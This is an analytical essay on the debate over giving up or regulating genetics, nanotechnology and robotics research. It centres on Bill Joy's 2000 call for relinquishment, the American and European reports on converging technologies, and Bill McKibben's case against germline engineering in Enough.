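# The debate over halting or regulating genetics, nanotechnology and robotics research

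## Which technologies was the debate about, and what does it mean to give one up?

The debate over genetics, nanotechnology and robotics research is about whether societies should halt, restrict or supervise work that could do great harm as well as great good. People had argued about the hazards of each field for decades. In the April 2000 issue of *Wired*, Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, treated the three as a single problem and proposed giving up some of the research. Three years later the environmental writer Bill McKibben came to a similar conclusion in his book *Enough*, though he worried less about human survival than about human lives losing their meaning. Engineers, philosophers and government panels responded to both men, and some called for more research.

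Much of the disagreement came from people using words loosely. "Nanotechnology" could mean a product such as sunscreen or a machine that existed only in theory, and "giving up" a technology could mean anything from a voluntary promise among colleagues to a legal ban enforced with prison sentences.

### Three fields and one shared worry

Joy abbreviated genetics, nanotechnology and robotics as GNR. In 2000, genetics was the furthest along in practice. Drug companies sold human insulin made by engineered bacteria, farmers grew genetically modified crops, and in June two rival teams announced a rough draft of the human genome. Factories were full of robotic arms, but in this debate "robotics" also includes artificial intelligence. The best-known achievement in AI was IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which had beaten the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 but could only play chess. Nanotechnology,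 the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules, was the newest name of the three.

Joy grouped things as different as a crop, a chess computer and a very small particle because of self-replication, the ability of a thing to make copies of itself. The Register (2000), a British technology news site, identified this as his main concern in its report on the essay. If something copies itself once an hour and every copy does the same, there are 2^24 of them, or about 17 million, after a day and about 280 trillion after two days, without anyone doing further work. In reality the growth slows when material or energy runs out, or when something destroys the copies faster than they appear. But the size of the original release hardly matters, which is not true of a bomb or a chemical spill.

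The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil had helped alert Joy to these dangers but disagreed with him about the remedy. According to Kurzweil's *Promise + Peril* (2000), Joy expected the first danger to be disease organisms designed in a college laboratory, then self-replicating machines built with nanotechnology, and last robots whose intelligence rivals and then exceeds that of humans. Kurzweil thought the self-replicating machines were at least one decade away and probably more than two.

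Self-replication works differently in each technology. A virus or bacterium already copies itself, so a biologist only has to change what it does. An engineer building a self-replicating nanomachine would have to design the copying from scratch. A robot might reproduce by running a factory that makes robots or, if the danger lies in its software, by copying a file. Kurzweil pointed out that the computer virus was by then a working example of a non-biological replicator.

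### Assemblers, nanomaterials and two kinds of genetic change

A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, the width of a few atoms. A nanomaterial is an ordinary manufactured material whose particles or structures are on that scale. By the early 2000s cosmetics companies were selling sunscreens that contained tiny particles of titanium dioxide or zinc oxide, which block ultraviolet light without leaving the skin white. Such particles cannot copy themselves or follow instructions. People worry about what they do in a lung or a river, as they do with asbestos or soot. *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004), a report by the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, and the Royal Academy of Engineering, called for immediate research on the health and environmental effects of nanoparticles.

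A molecular assembler is a hypothetical machine that would build products by placing atoms or molecules one by one. The engineer Eric Drexler popularized the idea in the 1980s. Since an assembler would itself be an arrangement of atoms, one with the right instructions could in principle build another. "Gray goo" is an imagined disaster in which such self-replicating machines consume living matter faster than anyone can stop them. Nobody had built an assembler in 2000, and chemists disputed whether anybody could.

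So a person could be alarmed by assemblers and relaxed about sunscreen, or the reverse. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007), in *Knots and Strands*, described nanotechnology as a common label for a mixed collection of projects and visions. Some risk assessors considered only new materials and medical devices, while others insisted on including molecular manufacturing, and their choice became part of what they meant by the word. Fuller (2009), in *Knowledge politics and new converging technologies*, quoted the science writer Philip Ball's complaint that chemists have been manipulating matter at the atomic scale for two centuries. Anyone who wants to give up nanotechnology therefore has to say where it stops and chemistry begins.

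Somatic gene therapy changes genes in a patient's body cells, such as those in the blood or lungs, and is not intended to affect descendants. Germline editing changes the genes of an embryo, egg or sperm, so the person who grows from it carries the change and can pass it on. Doctors had been running trials of somatic gene therapy since 1990. Biologists had been making heritable changes in mice since the early 1980s, but germline editing in people was still a proposal. The two can share many laboratory techniques, but germline editing also affects descendants, who, unlike a patient, cannot consent to it. McKibben's objections to genetic engineering are mainly to germline editing.

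### Two official plans for convergence

Joy grouped the fields because of self-replication. American science officials grouped them because together they might raise human abilities, and so wanted more of the research. The National Science Foundation, which pays for much of the basic research in the United States, and the Department of Commerce held a workshop on this possibility on 3 and 4 December 2001. Mihail Roco, an engineer who led the foundation's work on nanotechnology, and William Sims Bainbridge, a sociologist there, published the results the following June in *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance* (Roco and Bainbridge, 2002).

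Roco and Bainbridge's converging technologies were nanotechnology, biotechnology (including genetic engineering), information technology and cognitive science, or NBIC. The list overlaps with GNR, but it adds cognitive science and doesn't list robotics separately, though robots appear throughout the volume. Roco and Bainbridge argued that the fields converge because everything they deal with, from nerve cells to computer chips, consists of the same atoms and molecules, so tools for working at the nanoscale serve all of them. They drew the four fields as the corners of a tetrahedron, in which the edges represent the six possible pairs, the faces the four possible trios and the solid the whole set.

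The European experts who took up the subject two years later gave more detail on how the fields help one another. Nanotechnology gives biologists new probes and sensors, and biology gives nanotechnologists mechanisms that cells already use to recognise and transport molecules. Computing lets both groups model processes too complicated to work out by hand. Halting work in one field may therefore slow another, and progress in a permitted field may advance a forbidden one.

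Contributors to the American workshop came from government, universities and business, including NASA, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, the Naval Research Laboratory, IBM, Hewlett-Packard, Boeing and Raytheon. Among them were the former House Speaker Newt Gingrich and the MIT sociologist Sherry Turkle. The contributors listed twenty benefits that might arrive within ten to twenty years, including fast direct connections between brains and machines, bodies more resistant to ageing, uncrewed combat vehicles, and control over the genetics of humans, animals and crops. They expected wide agreement on the ethics of genetic control to form along the way.

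Roco and Bainbridge mainly recommended that the federal government make converging technologies for human performance a national research priority. They also wanted universities to rebuild their courses around what the sciences have in common. To address the risks, they asked for money to study the social consequences from the beginning, and for a government body to watch for unwanted side effects and correct them. But they also warned that barriers to progress might harden if people hesitated.

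The European Commission responded by setting up a group of 25 experts in December 2003, chaired by the historian Kristine Bruland of the University of Oslo. Its members included a nanochemist, several economists and philosophers, a physicist who worked on peace research and the retired chief executive of the Wellcome Trust Genome Campus. Nordmann, the group's rapporteur, wrote up their conclusions in *Converging Technologies* (2004).

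The European group began by redefining converging technologies as those that "enable each other in the pursuit of a common goal". Because convergence now required a goal, somebody had to choose one, and improving human performance was only one of many possibilities. The group proposed that scientists, social researchers and the affected public choose together, and it offered deliberately modest examples: converging technologies for treating obesity, processing natural language and "intelligent dwelling".

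The group made 16 recommendations. Several were about money and organisation, such as an office to bring researchers together and a competition for centres of excellence. Others concerned control, including a permanent observatory to follow the research as it happened, social scientists working alongside the laboratories, a wider remit for ethical review, and a strict separation between European work and military ambitions. The group also wanted engineering *for* the mind and body rather than *of* them. It preferred, for example, better surroundings for making decisions, or devices with which people monitor their own health, to implants that enhance healthy people. This distinction is not perfectly clear. One project the group described with approval was an artificial hand that patients would control through electrodes or implanted chips, although its purpose was to restore a lost ability.

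Nordmann later summarised the contrast by saying that the Americans believed people need new technology to realise human potential, while the Europeans believed people need social innovation to realise the potential of technology. Fuller found that the American version had far more influence on later scholarship. After 2002, writers mostly used "converging technologies" in the American sense and usually mentioned the European reports only as criticism of it.

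Neither panel called for a halt to research. Even the demand to put social goals first concerned only the direction of research. The Europeans wanted public investment too, and they argued that researchers who took public concerns into account early would have less reason to fear over-regulation or rejection later.

### From a guideline to giving up knowledge

Between carrying on as before and stopping altogether there are at least six possible responses. From mildest to strictest they run as follows.

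1. Professional guidelines are rules that researchers adopt for themselves, with no law behind them. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded, proposed one under which nanotechnologists would not develop physical things able to self-replicate in a natural environment.
2. Regulation lets research or use go on under legal rules, such as licences, inspections, screening or liability. The Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering recommended it to control people's exposure to nanoparticles.
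3. A moratorium is a halt for a set time or until a stated condition is met. In 1974 a group of American biologists asked colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments in splicing DNA until scientists could meet and weigh the hazards.
4. A ban on an application forbids one use, with no set end. Britain's Human Reproductive Cloning Act of 2001 made it a crime to place a cloned human embryo in a woman's womb.
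5. A ban on a line of research forbids the experiments themselves. Germany's Embryo Protection Act, in force since 1991, forbids scientists to create human embryos for research.
6. Relinquishment, in Joy's sense, limits the development of technologies judged too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. Joy's own proposal is the example.

A call to "ban human cloning" could mean a ban on the birth of cloned children, as in Britain, or a ban on the research as well, as in Germany. In the same year that Britain outlawed such births, it allowed licensed scientists to clone human embryos to study serious diseases. The laboratory steps are identical until someone transfers the embryo to a womb, so the permitted research kept adding to knowledge that would make the forbidden use easier. Germany banned the experiments too, and so gave up any treatments its scientists might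 have developed from such embryos.

The two broadest forms of giving up a technology, banning research and limiting the pursuit of knowledge, are easy to confuse. In *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, published in the magazine *Technology Review*, Kurzweil and the MIT computer scientist Michael Dertouzos argued about Joy's essay. The editors summed up Joy's position as a call to renounce certain lines of research, including nanotechnology. That is close, but a ban on research can apply only to laboratory work, while limiting the pursuit of knowledge could also cover theory, computer simulation and perhaps the publication of existing results.

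These measures can vary in breadth as well as strictness. Kurzweil framed the issue as how broadly to relinquish technology. Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who killed three people with home-made bombs, took the broadest position and wanted to renounce all modern technology. A narrower option is to give up an entire field, such as nanotechnology. Kurzweil's "fine-grained" relinquishment is narrower still and gives up only specific dangerous designs or capabilities while the rest of the field continues. His examples included the Foresight guideline and a ban on self-replicating machines that carry their own copying instructions.

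That ban would still allow a limited kind of replicator. In the "broadcast architecture" designed by the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle, each machine would have to get its copying instructions from a secure central server and could not reproduce without it. Living cells carry their instructions in their own DNA, so an engineered germ could not be stopped this way.

According to Kurzweil, he and Joy agreed that technology should keep advancing and that people had to deal actively with its dangers. They disagreed about how much to give up. Kurzweil was willing to give up particular designs, but he understood Joy to be asking people to give up whole fields.

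## What did Bill Joy want given up, and why?

Bill Joy had spent 25 years building computers and software before he began to worry about where they were leading. He was the main designer of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system and a lead developer of the Java programming language, and he insisted that he was not a Luddite. In the autumn of 1998, he talked with Kurzweil in a hotel bar after a conference. Kurzweil told him that people were going to become robots or merge with them, and gave him part of a forthcoming book. Joy read a passage in it about people growing so dependent on machines that they could no longer switch them off. The passage was by Kaczynski, which readers learn only when they turn the page. Joy thought Kaczynski's bombings were murderous and insane, but he saw some merit in the passage.

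Joy (2000), in *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads*, the text of a short talk from October 1999, warned that the new technologies would be small, portable and usable by small groups, and so harder to control than the weapons of the twentieth century. At that point he asked only for a discussion of what people wanted to become. Six months later he expanded the talk for *Wired* as *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), and there he called for relinquishment.

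### The argument step by step

Joy's essay is partly a memoir and digresses into science fiction and the history of the atomic bomb. His argument can be reduced to five premises and a conclusion.

1. The products of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics can copy themselves, so a single accident or attack can spread without limit.
2. Knowledge alone will be enough to misuse them. Individuals and small groups will be able to do what once took a government.
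3. Companies are developing them for profit and in competition with one another, which makes them hard to contain.
4. Defensive shields would fail, or would be at least as dangerous as the things they guard against.
5. Moving into space would not save us.
6. Therefore the only realistic course is relinquishment.

Joy knew about runaway copying from computer networks, where at worst it takes down a network. He feared that copying in the physical world could do far more damage. The Harvard Crimson reported that in May 2000, the day after the "I Love You" virus struck computers around the world, he told a Harvard audience that someone might soon spread a self-propagating bomb just as easily.

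Joy had much better evidence of self-replication for some of the technologies than for others. Germs already copy themselves, but for robots he relied on forecasts by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, and on his own expectation that computers would be a million times as powerful in 2030 as in 2000. He thought that would be enough for an intelligent robot, and that a robot that could build copies of itself would be only a small step further. But faster hardware alone does not make a machine intelligent, and Joy wrote that in decades of designing processors and software he had never felt he was designing an intelligent machine.

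Joy's case that self-copying nanomachines were coming was weaker still. Around 1990, physicists had persuaded him that nanotechnology might not work, or not soon. He changed his mind in the summer of 1999, when the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that electronic circuits made from single molecules had become practical. He then thought the breakthrough to molecular assemblers "quite likely" within 20 years. But a molecule that acts as a switch is far from being an assembler. Joy connected the two mainly by arguing that molecular electronics would make a great deal of money, which would draw investment into the rest of nanotechnology.

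The argument depends mostly on the second premise, that knowledge is enough. An atomic bomb requires plutonium or enriched uranium, which very few people can get. Joy thought the new technologies would require nothing comparable, and he coined the phrase "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" to describe the result. In an interview in Salon's *Killjoy* (2000), he explained how this might happen. Ordinary people would own enormously powerful computers and be able to manufacture whatever they designed on them, so a disturbed person could design and make a new disease.

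Joy made two predictions, one about designing and one about making. He had good reasons for the first, since biologists were already doing more of their work on computers. The second was much more speculative. He acknowledged to Casey Walker, in *An Interview with Bill Joy*, also from 2000, that biologists still needed laboratory experiments, though he expected that barrier to disappear over time. Whether it does affects the case for limiting the pursuit of knowledge, which is strongest if there is nothing else to control. If a would-be attacker with a design still needs a machine, an ingredient or a supplier, a government can control those instead.

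Joy was also inconsistent about whom he feared. He told Salon that commercial companies did not worry him and that he wanted to keep the technology from "crazy people". But he told Walker that he was less concerned about a James Bond villain than about a normal business venture with a disastrous outcome that nobody had foreseen. Keeping dangerous information from the public might stop a murderous loner, but it would not prevent a mistake by a respectable company that already has the information.

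On the third premise, Joy contrasted the new technologies with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, which governments had mostly developed in their own laboratories. A government can shut its own laboratories, but it has less control over thousands of firms that expect to make fortunes, and each firm has a reason to continue if its rivals do. Joy told the *New York Times* reporter John Markoff (2000), in the week before the essay appeared, that he doubted commercial development could be restrained at all.

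Joy took his main example for the fourth premise from Drexler, who had proposed a nanotechnological "immune system" that would patrol the biosphere and destroy dangerous replicators. Joy replied that an immune system can attack the body it protects, and that nothing would prevent this one from attacking living things. He also compared it with the Reagan administration's plan for a shield against Soviet missiles, which could never have stopped all of them. He told Walker that defence has to be perfect, stopping every virus, including those nobody has seen before, because an attacker needs only one that works.

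The autoimmune objection to Drexler's shield is reasonable, but Joy extended it to genetics and robotics in two sentences, without discussing vaccines, disease surveillance or any other specific defence. The demand for perfection is also too strong, because a defence that stops most epidemics, or slows one until doctors have a treatment, still saves lives. A defence has to be perfect only if a single failure would kill everybody, and Joy had not shown that it would. Kurzweil was among those who replied that defence can work.

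Joy briefly considered escape into space. Some people had suggested colonising the galaxy with probes that copy themselves as they travel from star to star. He asked who would take responsibility for everyone left behind, and whether the colonists would take the danger with them. He did not mention that the probes would themselves be self-replicating machines, which the colonists would be trying to escape.

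Joy reached his conclusion by elimination, which only works if the list of alternatives is complete. He considered shields, space and relinquishment, but left out most of what governments normally do about dangerous things, such as licensing the people who handle them or making companies pay for the harm they cause. He came closest to discussing these measures in an endnote citing David Forrest, who had written on the regulation of nanotechnology. Forrest argued that no developer could ever cover the cost of destroying the biosphere, so legal liability could not take the place of regulation. Joy wrote that this left government regulation, which was "not a comforting thought", and gave no further reason for rejecting it.

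Joy cited the philosopher John Leslie, who put the risk of human extinction at 30 percent or more, and Kurzweil, who gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through". Neither man could have measured these odds. If accepted, the figures give a strong reason to act, but they don't favour relinquishment over, say, strict licensing.

Some of what troubled Joy would remain even if a society banned every self-replicating machine. In the passage by Kaczynski, people hand decisions to machines because the machines decide better, until society becomes too complicated for anyone to take the decisions back. Alternatively, a small elite keeps control of the machines and no longer needs everyone else. Joy also doubted that a person who had transferred their mind into a robot would still be human. Late in the essay, he agreed with the Dalai Lama that neither material progress nor the pursuit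 of knowledge is the key to happiness.

### Which research would have stopped?

Joy wrote of technologies that are "too dangerous", of "certain kinds of knowledge" and of "certain GNR technologies", but he never named an experiment, laboratory or line of research that should close. He thought people would first have to agree, as a species, on what they wanted and where they were going, and that they might then understand what to relinquish. Nobody had reached such an agreement, and he admitted that humanity might not have the wisdom for it.

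Most of the clues in Joy's essay suggest that he wanted something narrower than giving up whole fields. He thought golden rice, which engineers had altered to contain vitamin A, was probably a good thing if they developed it carefully. His main concern about genetic engineering, which he called narrow, was that it would give someone the power to create a plague that kills selectively. In nanotechnology, he worried most about accidents with replicating assemblers. On this evidence, he would have allowed gene therapy and sunscreen but stopped work on engineered plagues and self-copying machines. That position is fairly close to Kurzweil's fine-grained relinquishment.

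But there is also evidence for the broader reading, and Kurzweil was not being unfair when he took Joy to mean whole fields. Joy believed that a series of small, individually sensible advances adds up to great danger. If so, giving up only the last step may not be enough, because by then everyone has the knowledge needed to take it. He also wrote that the breakthrough to "wild self-replication" could come suddenly, without the large and difficult final stage that the builders of the atomic bomb had to get through. Someone who took both points seriously would want to stop well before the dangerous design, which would mean stopping a good deal of harmless research.

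The gap is widest in robotics. Joy proposed no limit on computing power, though it was the natural thing to limit because his whole timetable for intelligent machines depended on computers getting faster. He told Salon that the speed of personal computers was largely beyond his control, and that he had sent the essay to Andy Grove and Gordon Moore of the chip maker Intel. He was working at the time on making software more reliable. He thought this work helped defenders more than attackers, and he wrote that he would be morally obliged to stop if he came to believe it made the world worse.

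Readers noticed the vagueness immediately. Dixon (2000), in *Manifest Technology*, a newspaper article announcing one of Joy's lectures, understood him to be raising the possibility of voluntary relinquishment, and found little practical advice beyond that. Joy later said he had left out remedies on purpose. When Reiss (2003), in *Hope Is a Lousy Defense*, an interview for *Wired*, pointed out that he had not written about what needed to be done, Joy answered that a set of solutions would have made the essay less striking. That is probably true, but solutions would also have given his critics something definite to argue with. Many of them argued instead against a total ban, which he had not proposed.

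### Inspections, trade secrets and an oath

Joy said more about how to enforce relinquishment than about what it would cover, and the relinquishment he described does not sound voluntary. He wanted a verification regime, a system for checking that nobody was doing the forbidden work. It would resemble the one for biological weapons "but on an unprecedented scale", and cover computer networks as well as physical laboratories. He took hope from the American decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries. He also thought getting rid of nuclear weapons would help people form a habit of giving up dangerous technologies.

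Biological weapons were an odd model for inspection, since the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 provides for no routine inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which Joy also cited, was a better model because it provides for inspections of commercial factories. Joy himself identified the central difficulty, writing that checking becomes harder as forbidden work becomes harder to tell from permitted work, and that the new technologies do not divide clearly into military and commercial uses. By that reasoning, relinquishment would be extremely hard to verify, yet he called the problem difficult but solvable.

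Companies would also object to inspectors who could see their trade secrets, so Joy suggested new forms of protection for intellectual property. He gave Salon the example of an unpublished patent. A firm studying a dangerous virus to find a cure could own its discovery without revealing how the virus works. Joy acknowledged that a competitor could infringe a patent it couldn't read, and said the idea reminded him of Kafka.

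Because inspectors cannot watch everybody, Joy also wanted scientists and engineers to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and to report colleagues who broke it, even if doing so seriously harmed them. He supported a call by Hans Bethe, who had worked on the atomic bomb, for scientists to stop all work on weapons of mass destruction. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Do no harm,' scientists are told* reported that Joy was still promoting the oath at a conference in Maine that autumn.

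Joy acknowledged that verification would set the protection of everyone against individual privacy and companies' wish for secrecy, and he expected "strong resistance to this loss of privacy and freedom of action". The loss follows from his second premise, that anyone with a computer could do serious harm. Inspectors would therefore have to be able to look at anyone's computer, whereas they would need to visit only government sites if only governments could do such harm.

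Joy did not say who would run the system, how it would punish offenders or what would happen to a country that refused to join. When Salon asked him whether an international body or the scientists should be in control, he answered with seven reasons why these technologies are harder to regulate than nuclear ones. Those reasons are also obstacles to relinquishment. Three had appeared in his essay: the technologies copy themselves, they are commercial, and anyone can get hold of the tools. The others were the speed of progress, the impossibility of calling back something released into the environment, the blurring of the line between machines and living things, and the difficulty of predicting what will happen.

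In the same interview, Joy gave the most general version of his position, which was that individuals cannot be free to use anything that powerful, so society has to restrict their actions, the information or the tools. His essay had emphasized knowledge, but he now seemed open to restricting actions or tools, which would be closer to ordinary regulation.

### From relinquishment to insurance

Soon after the essay appeared, Joy published a short list of suggestions in the *Washington Post*. He told Reiss in 2003 that he wished it had received more attention. By then he had left Sun and written two book manuscripts on the subject. The first was a warning that he thought nobody needed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The second contained his prescriptions, and he was holding it back because he was not satisfied with them.

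Joy said he stood by everything he had written in 2000, but his idea of who should act had become clearer. He thought scientists would have to police themselves and international organisations should take the lead in promoting ethical conduct. He thought only a catastrophe would make the scientific community accept this. He did not want the government to do it because he thought centralised strategies did not work, and he gave the example of Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon programme for searching personal records for signs of terrorism.

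Joy warned in 2000 that people would lose some of their liberty through relinquishment, but in 2003 he told Reiss that they might have to give up some of the power of high technology to keep their civil liberties. He reasoned that a government frightened of terrorists with such weapons could build a police state. The two claims conflict if inspectors have to force scientists to hold back. Voluntary restraint would avoid that conflict, but Joy never explained how self-policing would stop the lone attacker he had described to Salon.

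In a June 2004 *New York Times Magazine* profile by Jon Gertner, Joy put the chance of a "civilization-changing event" in double digits and perhaps as high as 50 percent. According to a summary in The Kurzweil Library's *Proceed With Caution* (2004), he had research accidents in mind as well as terrorism, and he pointed out that scientists had recently assembled the polio virus in a laboratory. The 50 percent was his own judgement, and a "civilization-changing event" is vaguer than extinction, so the figure does not show whether he had become more worried since 2000.

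Joy now proposed that companies be required to insure themselves against catastrophe if their peers judged their research risky, and that guilds of scientists have the authority to limit access to dangerous ideas. *Bill Joy in NYT require insurance for risky research*, a post by JohnHeron on the Foresight Institute's website, quoted Gertner's account in the profile of how this might stop a company. A guild could refuse it genetic information, the cost of insurance could bankrupt it, or the expense could scare off investors. Joy said that markets are very good at "go" and bad at "stop", and that the world needed "a little bit of stop right now".

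This is very different from a worldwide system of inspection. A company could continue its research if it could afford the premium, and knowledge could exist as long as a guild decided who saw it. Joy still wanted some information kept secret. *A recipe for destruction* (Kurzweil and Joy, 2005), a *New York Times* article on the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, was again about what people might do with dangerous knowledge.

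Joy went further in a 2006 piece for *New Scientist*, proposing insurance as an alternative to regulation (quoted in the Foresight Institute's *Bill Joy suggests insurance as risk reduction mechanism for nanotechnology*). Actuaries, who calculate risks for insurers, would put a price on catastrophe, and companies would withdraw the most dangerous products because they cost too much to insure. Even new drugs would reach the market based on an economic estimate of their risk, without a regulator ruling on their safety.

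The best objection to compulsory insurance is in Joy's endnote from 2000. If no company could cover the cost of destroying the biosphere, no insurer could either. If insurers refused to cover the research, requiring insurance would effectively ban it. If they covered only losses they could afford to pay, the premium would not reflect the risk of the catastrophe that Joy most wanted to prevent. Insurance is better suited to smaller disasters, such as a laboratory leak that kills hundreds of people.

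Whether to call Joy an advocate of relinquishment, bans or regulation therefore depends on the year. "Relinquishment" was his own word in 2000, and it fits the position in his *Wired* essay. Although he did not draft a ban, a treaty that forbade certain research and sent inspectors to look for it would have been one, so people who cite him in favour of bans have a case. The insurance and guilds of 2004 are closer to regulation, because research could continue under conditions and somebody would have to compel companies to buy the insurance. By 2006 Joy disliked the word "regulation", but he had not taken back his earlier proposal, and his doubts in 2003 about his own prescriptions suggest that he had not settled on a replacement.

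## Why did Bill McKibben say "enough", and do his arguments hold?

In April 2003, fourteen years after warning general readers about global warming in *The End of Nature*, Bill McKibben published *Enough: Staying Human in an Engineered Age*. He mainly feared that the new technologies would work, so his case, unlike most of Joy's, would still stand if someone showed they were safe. If doctors could add genes to an embryo without mishap, and every couple who paid for a cheerful or musical child got one, Joy's argument about runaway copying would not apply. McKibben thought this outcome was the one most worth preventing, because the child's cheerfulness and music would no longer mean anything.

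McKibben also worried about accidents and discussed gray goo. But in Salon's *Human beings, as currently constituted, are good enough* (2003), an interview with the science writer Ralph Brave, he said that the threat to identity and meaning saddened him more than the practical dangers or even the danger to democracy. He saw germline engineering as the third threshold beyond which everything is different, after nuclear weapons and climate change.

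The book covers all three of Joy's technologies, but most of its argument is about genetics. In *Enough*, a review for the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, Chessa (2004) thought McKibben was weakest on nanotechnology, where the harms he described were vague. Brave agreed with much of the book, but in *Germline Warfare*, published in *The Nation*, he pointed out elementary mistakes about DNA and dismissed some of the medical nanorobots as science fiction. Such errors would weaken Joy's argument more than McKibben's, because McKibben only has to show that something would be lost *if* the technology worked, but they do affect how soon anyone needs to act.

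### What he would stop and what he would allow

McKibben drew a clearer line than Joy did, at least for genetics. In *Design-a-kid*, an article for *The Christian Century*, McKibben (2003) proposed a ban on germline engineering that would still let doctors develop somatic gene therapy and use genetic knowledge to improve cancer treatment. Couples who carry a serious inherited disease could screen their embryos and choose one without it. He would even tolerate cloning embryos for stem cells, after a temporary moratorium to work out safeguards against anyone growing a clone to full term.

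McKibben opposed germline engineering even to prevent disease. When Brave asked him about a patient with a high inherited risk of diabetes, for which scientists had found a genetic fix, he still said no. He called engineering embryos against illnesses that might develop later the steepest of slippery slopes. He did not believe clinics could repair embryos without going on to improve them. His childhood friend Kathy had died of cystic fibrosis, but he feared that doctors who learned to fix lungs like hers would soon alter tempers and brains.

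Salon's *Faster! Stronger! Less human!* (2003), a review of the book, replied that a society can draw a line wherever it likes, as abortion law does between the third month and the eighth. McKibben's position on embryo screening supports this reply. Chessa noted that McKibben admitted the boundary between disease and mere imperfection was murky there too, but still thought people could use screening without sliding into enhancement. It is hard to see why the same could not be true of repair.

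McKibben could point out that screening only lets a couple choose among embryos they might have had anyway, usually a handful, while an engineer could add a gene that neither parent carries. A clinic that crossed the line could therefore do less with screening than with engineering. That seems to me a good reason for stricter rules on engineering, though not obviously for refusing every repair.

McKibben wanted voters, not scientists or individual parents, to decide through ordinary politics. Some of the scientists he quoted helped his case. Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, had said that democracy works for easy problems but not when the issues become too complicated for laymen. A ban would not have to be permanent. Eric Lander, a leader of the Human Genome Project, had called in 2000 for an absolute ban on germline changes, so that society would have to repeal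 it before anyone went ahead.

McKibben was much less exact about robots and nanotechnology. Ronald Bailey, who reviewed the book in *Enough Already* for the libertarian magazine Reason, thought McKibben wanted all three fields halted. Brave noted that McKibben did not want to withdraw antibiotics or smash computers.

### Chosen genes and consent

Parents who engineer a child choose some of its traits without the child having a say, and McKibben argued that the parents' freedom to choose reduces the child's. Ordinary parents also try to shape their children, but a teenager can give up the piano or leave the church. Nobody, he argued, can rebel against proteins that their own cells produce for life. He compared engineering to giving a child a drug like Prozac from birth, except that a person can stop taking the drug.

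McKibben's examples mostly concern character. Gregory Stock, who ran a programme on medicine and technology at UCLA, had suggested that devout parents might want an even more devout child. McKibben asked whether such a child would be obeying anything other than its proteins. In *Enough*, he also imagined a happy sixteen-year-old who cannot tell whether she is falling in love or feeling the effects of an artificial chromosome that raises her serotonin.

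Bailey answered that nobody consents to their genes, including a child conceived in the usual way, who may inherit a grandmother's heart disease. Genes also don't fully determine how a person turns out. Identical twins share all their genes, yet by Bailey's figures their intelligence, personality and weight correlate only 60 to 70 percent. He thought a healthier and cleverer child would have more choices.

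Talbott's criticism in *Me and My Double Helixes* (2003) was more damaging because he opposed germline engineering himself. He argued that if an added gene makes a person a robot, so does an inherited one, and we are all robots already. He also thought that McKibben's example of the sixteen-year-old showed the opposite of what McKibben intended, because a girl who can question where her happiness comes from shows that she is more than her chemistry.

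These replies defeat the claim that engineering would turn children into automatons, but a trait that arises by chance still differs from one that somebody chose. Nobody chooses the quick temper a boy inherits, but if his parents ordered piety, he has to live with their wish, and they may expect him to be pious. Chessa thought this might do real harm, perhaps through the pressure of expectations, but that McKibben had not worked out how.

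In The Atlantic (2004), the philosopher Michael Sandel rejected the argument that chosen genes deny a child an open future, for much the same reason as Bailey. He worried instead about an "explosion" of responsibility, in which parents have to answer for every trait they chose or failed to choose. This could happen even if genes had only a modest effect, as long as people believed that parents were in control. The embryo screening that McKibben would permit raises the same problem.

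McKibben's and Bailey's arguments both depended on genes shaping people, but to different degrees at different points. McKibben cited studies attributing half or more of the variation in intelligence to heredity, which falls well short of showing that genes could make someone an automaton. Bailey played down the power of genes when answering the objection about freedom, then promised great benefits from improving them. The New Atlantis' *Gene Editing* pointed out that scientists are far from understanding the genetic basis of traits such as intelligence and athleticism. The less control scientists have over such traits, the weaker both McKibben's warning and Bailey's promise become.

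The objection about consent is weak for serious diseases. Hardly anyone would resent their parents for removing a gene for early Alzheimer's disease, if the procedure was safe.

### Would an engineered runner find any meaning in running?

McKibben thought that people had been losing sources of meaning for centuries. The car weakened the local community, television cut people off from their neighbours, and mass divorce made families less certain. That left the individual, who could still find meaning in effort and achievement. McKibben runs marathons. He wrote that if his parents had altered his body to make him faster, they would have taken away what he valued in running, because the achievement would have belonged partly to them and their geneticist.

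Bailey replied with the example of rock climbing. Ropes and pitons don't spoil a climb, and a climber with stronger muscles would look for a harder cliff. The satisfaction comes from reaching the limit of one's ability, wherever that is. McKibben later said almost the same thing in *Regular Old Intelligence is Sufficient*, a 2023 newsletter essay, where he wrote that people who lose themselves in an activity don't need to be good at it, only at the limit of what they can do. An engineered runner would have a limit too, and she could take as much pride in reaching it as a naturally gifted runner, who did nothing to earn her lungs.

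McKibben had a better version of the argument, about engineering what people want. At mile 23 of a marathon, part of a runner wants to stop, and she wonders whether to go on. If her parents had designed her to want athletic success above everything else, she might never wonder. McKibben valued this inner conflict so highly that he equated it with consciousness. Bailey's example of the climber doesn't refute this version, because the climber still decides for herself whether to climb.

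But producing such a runner would take extraordinarily precise control over motivation, which nobody had shown to be possible. Leonardo Digital Reviews found no convincing evidence in the book that life would stop surprising engineered people. At most, the argument supports a ban on designing temperaments, not on engineering stronger lungs.

McKibben also believed that limits matter because people can choose them. He wrote that beavers cannot hear running water without trying to dam it, but people can decide not to. He traced this idea of restraint through several religions, with examples including the Sabbath, when God looked at the world and stopped working. Restraint may well be admirable, but the fact that people can stop doesn't show when they should. Science Musings' *The evolution of technology* suggested that McKibben might have been just as happy to say "enough" on the eve of the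 Agricultural Revolution.

### Would the rich buy better genes?

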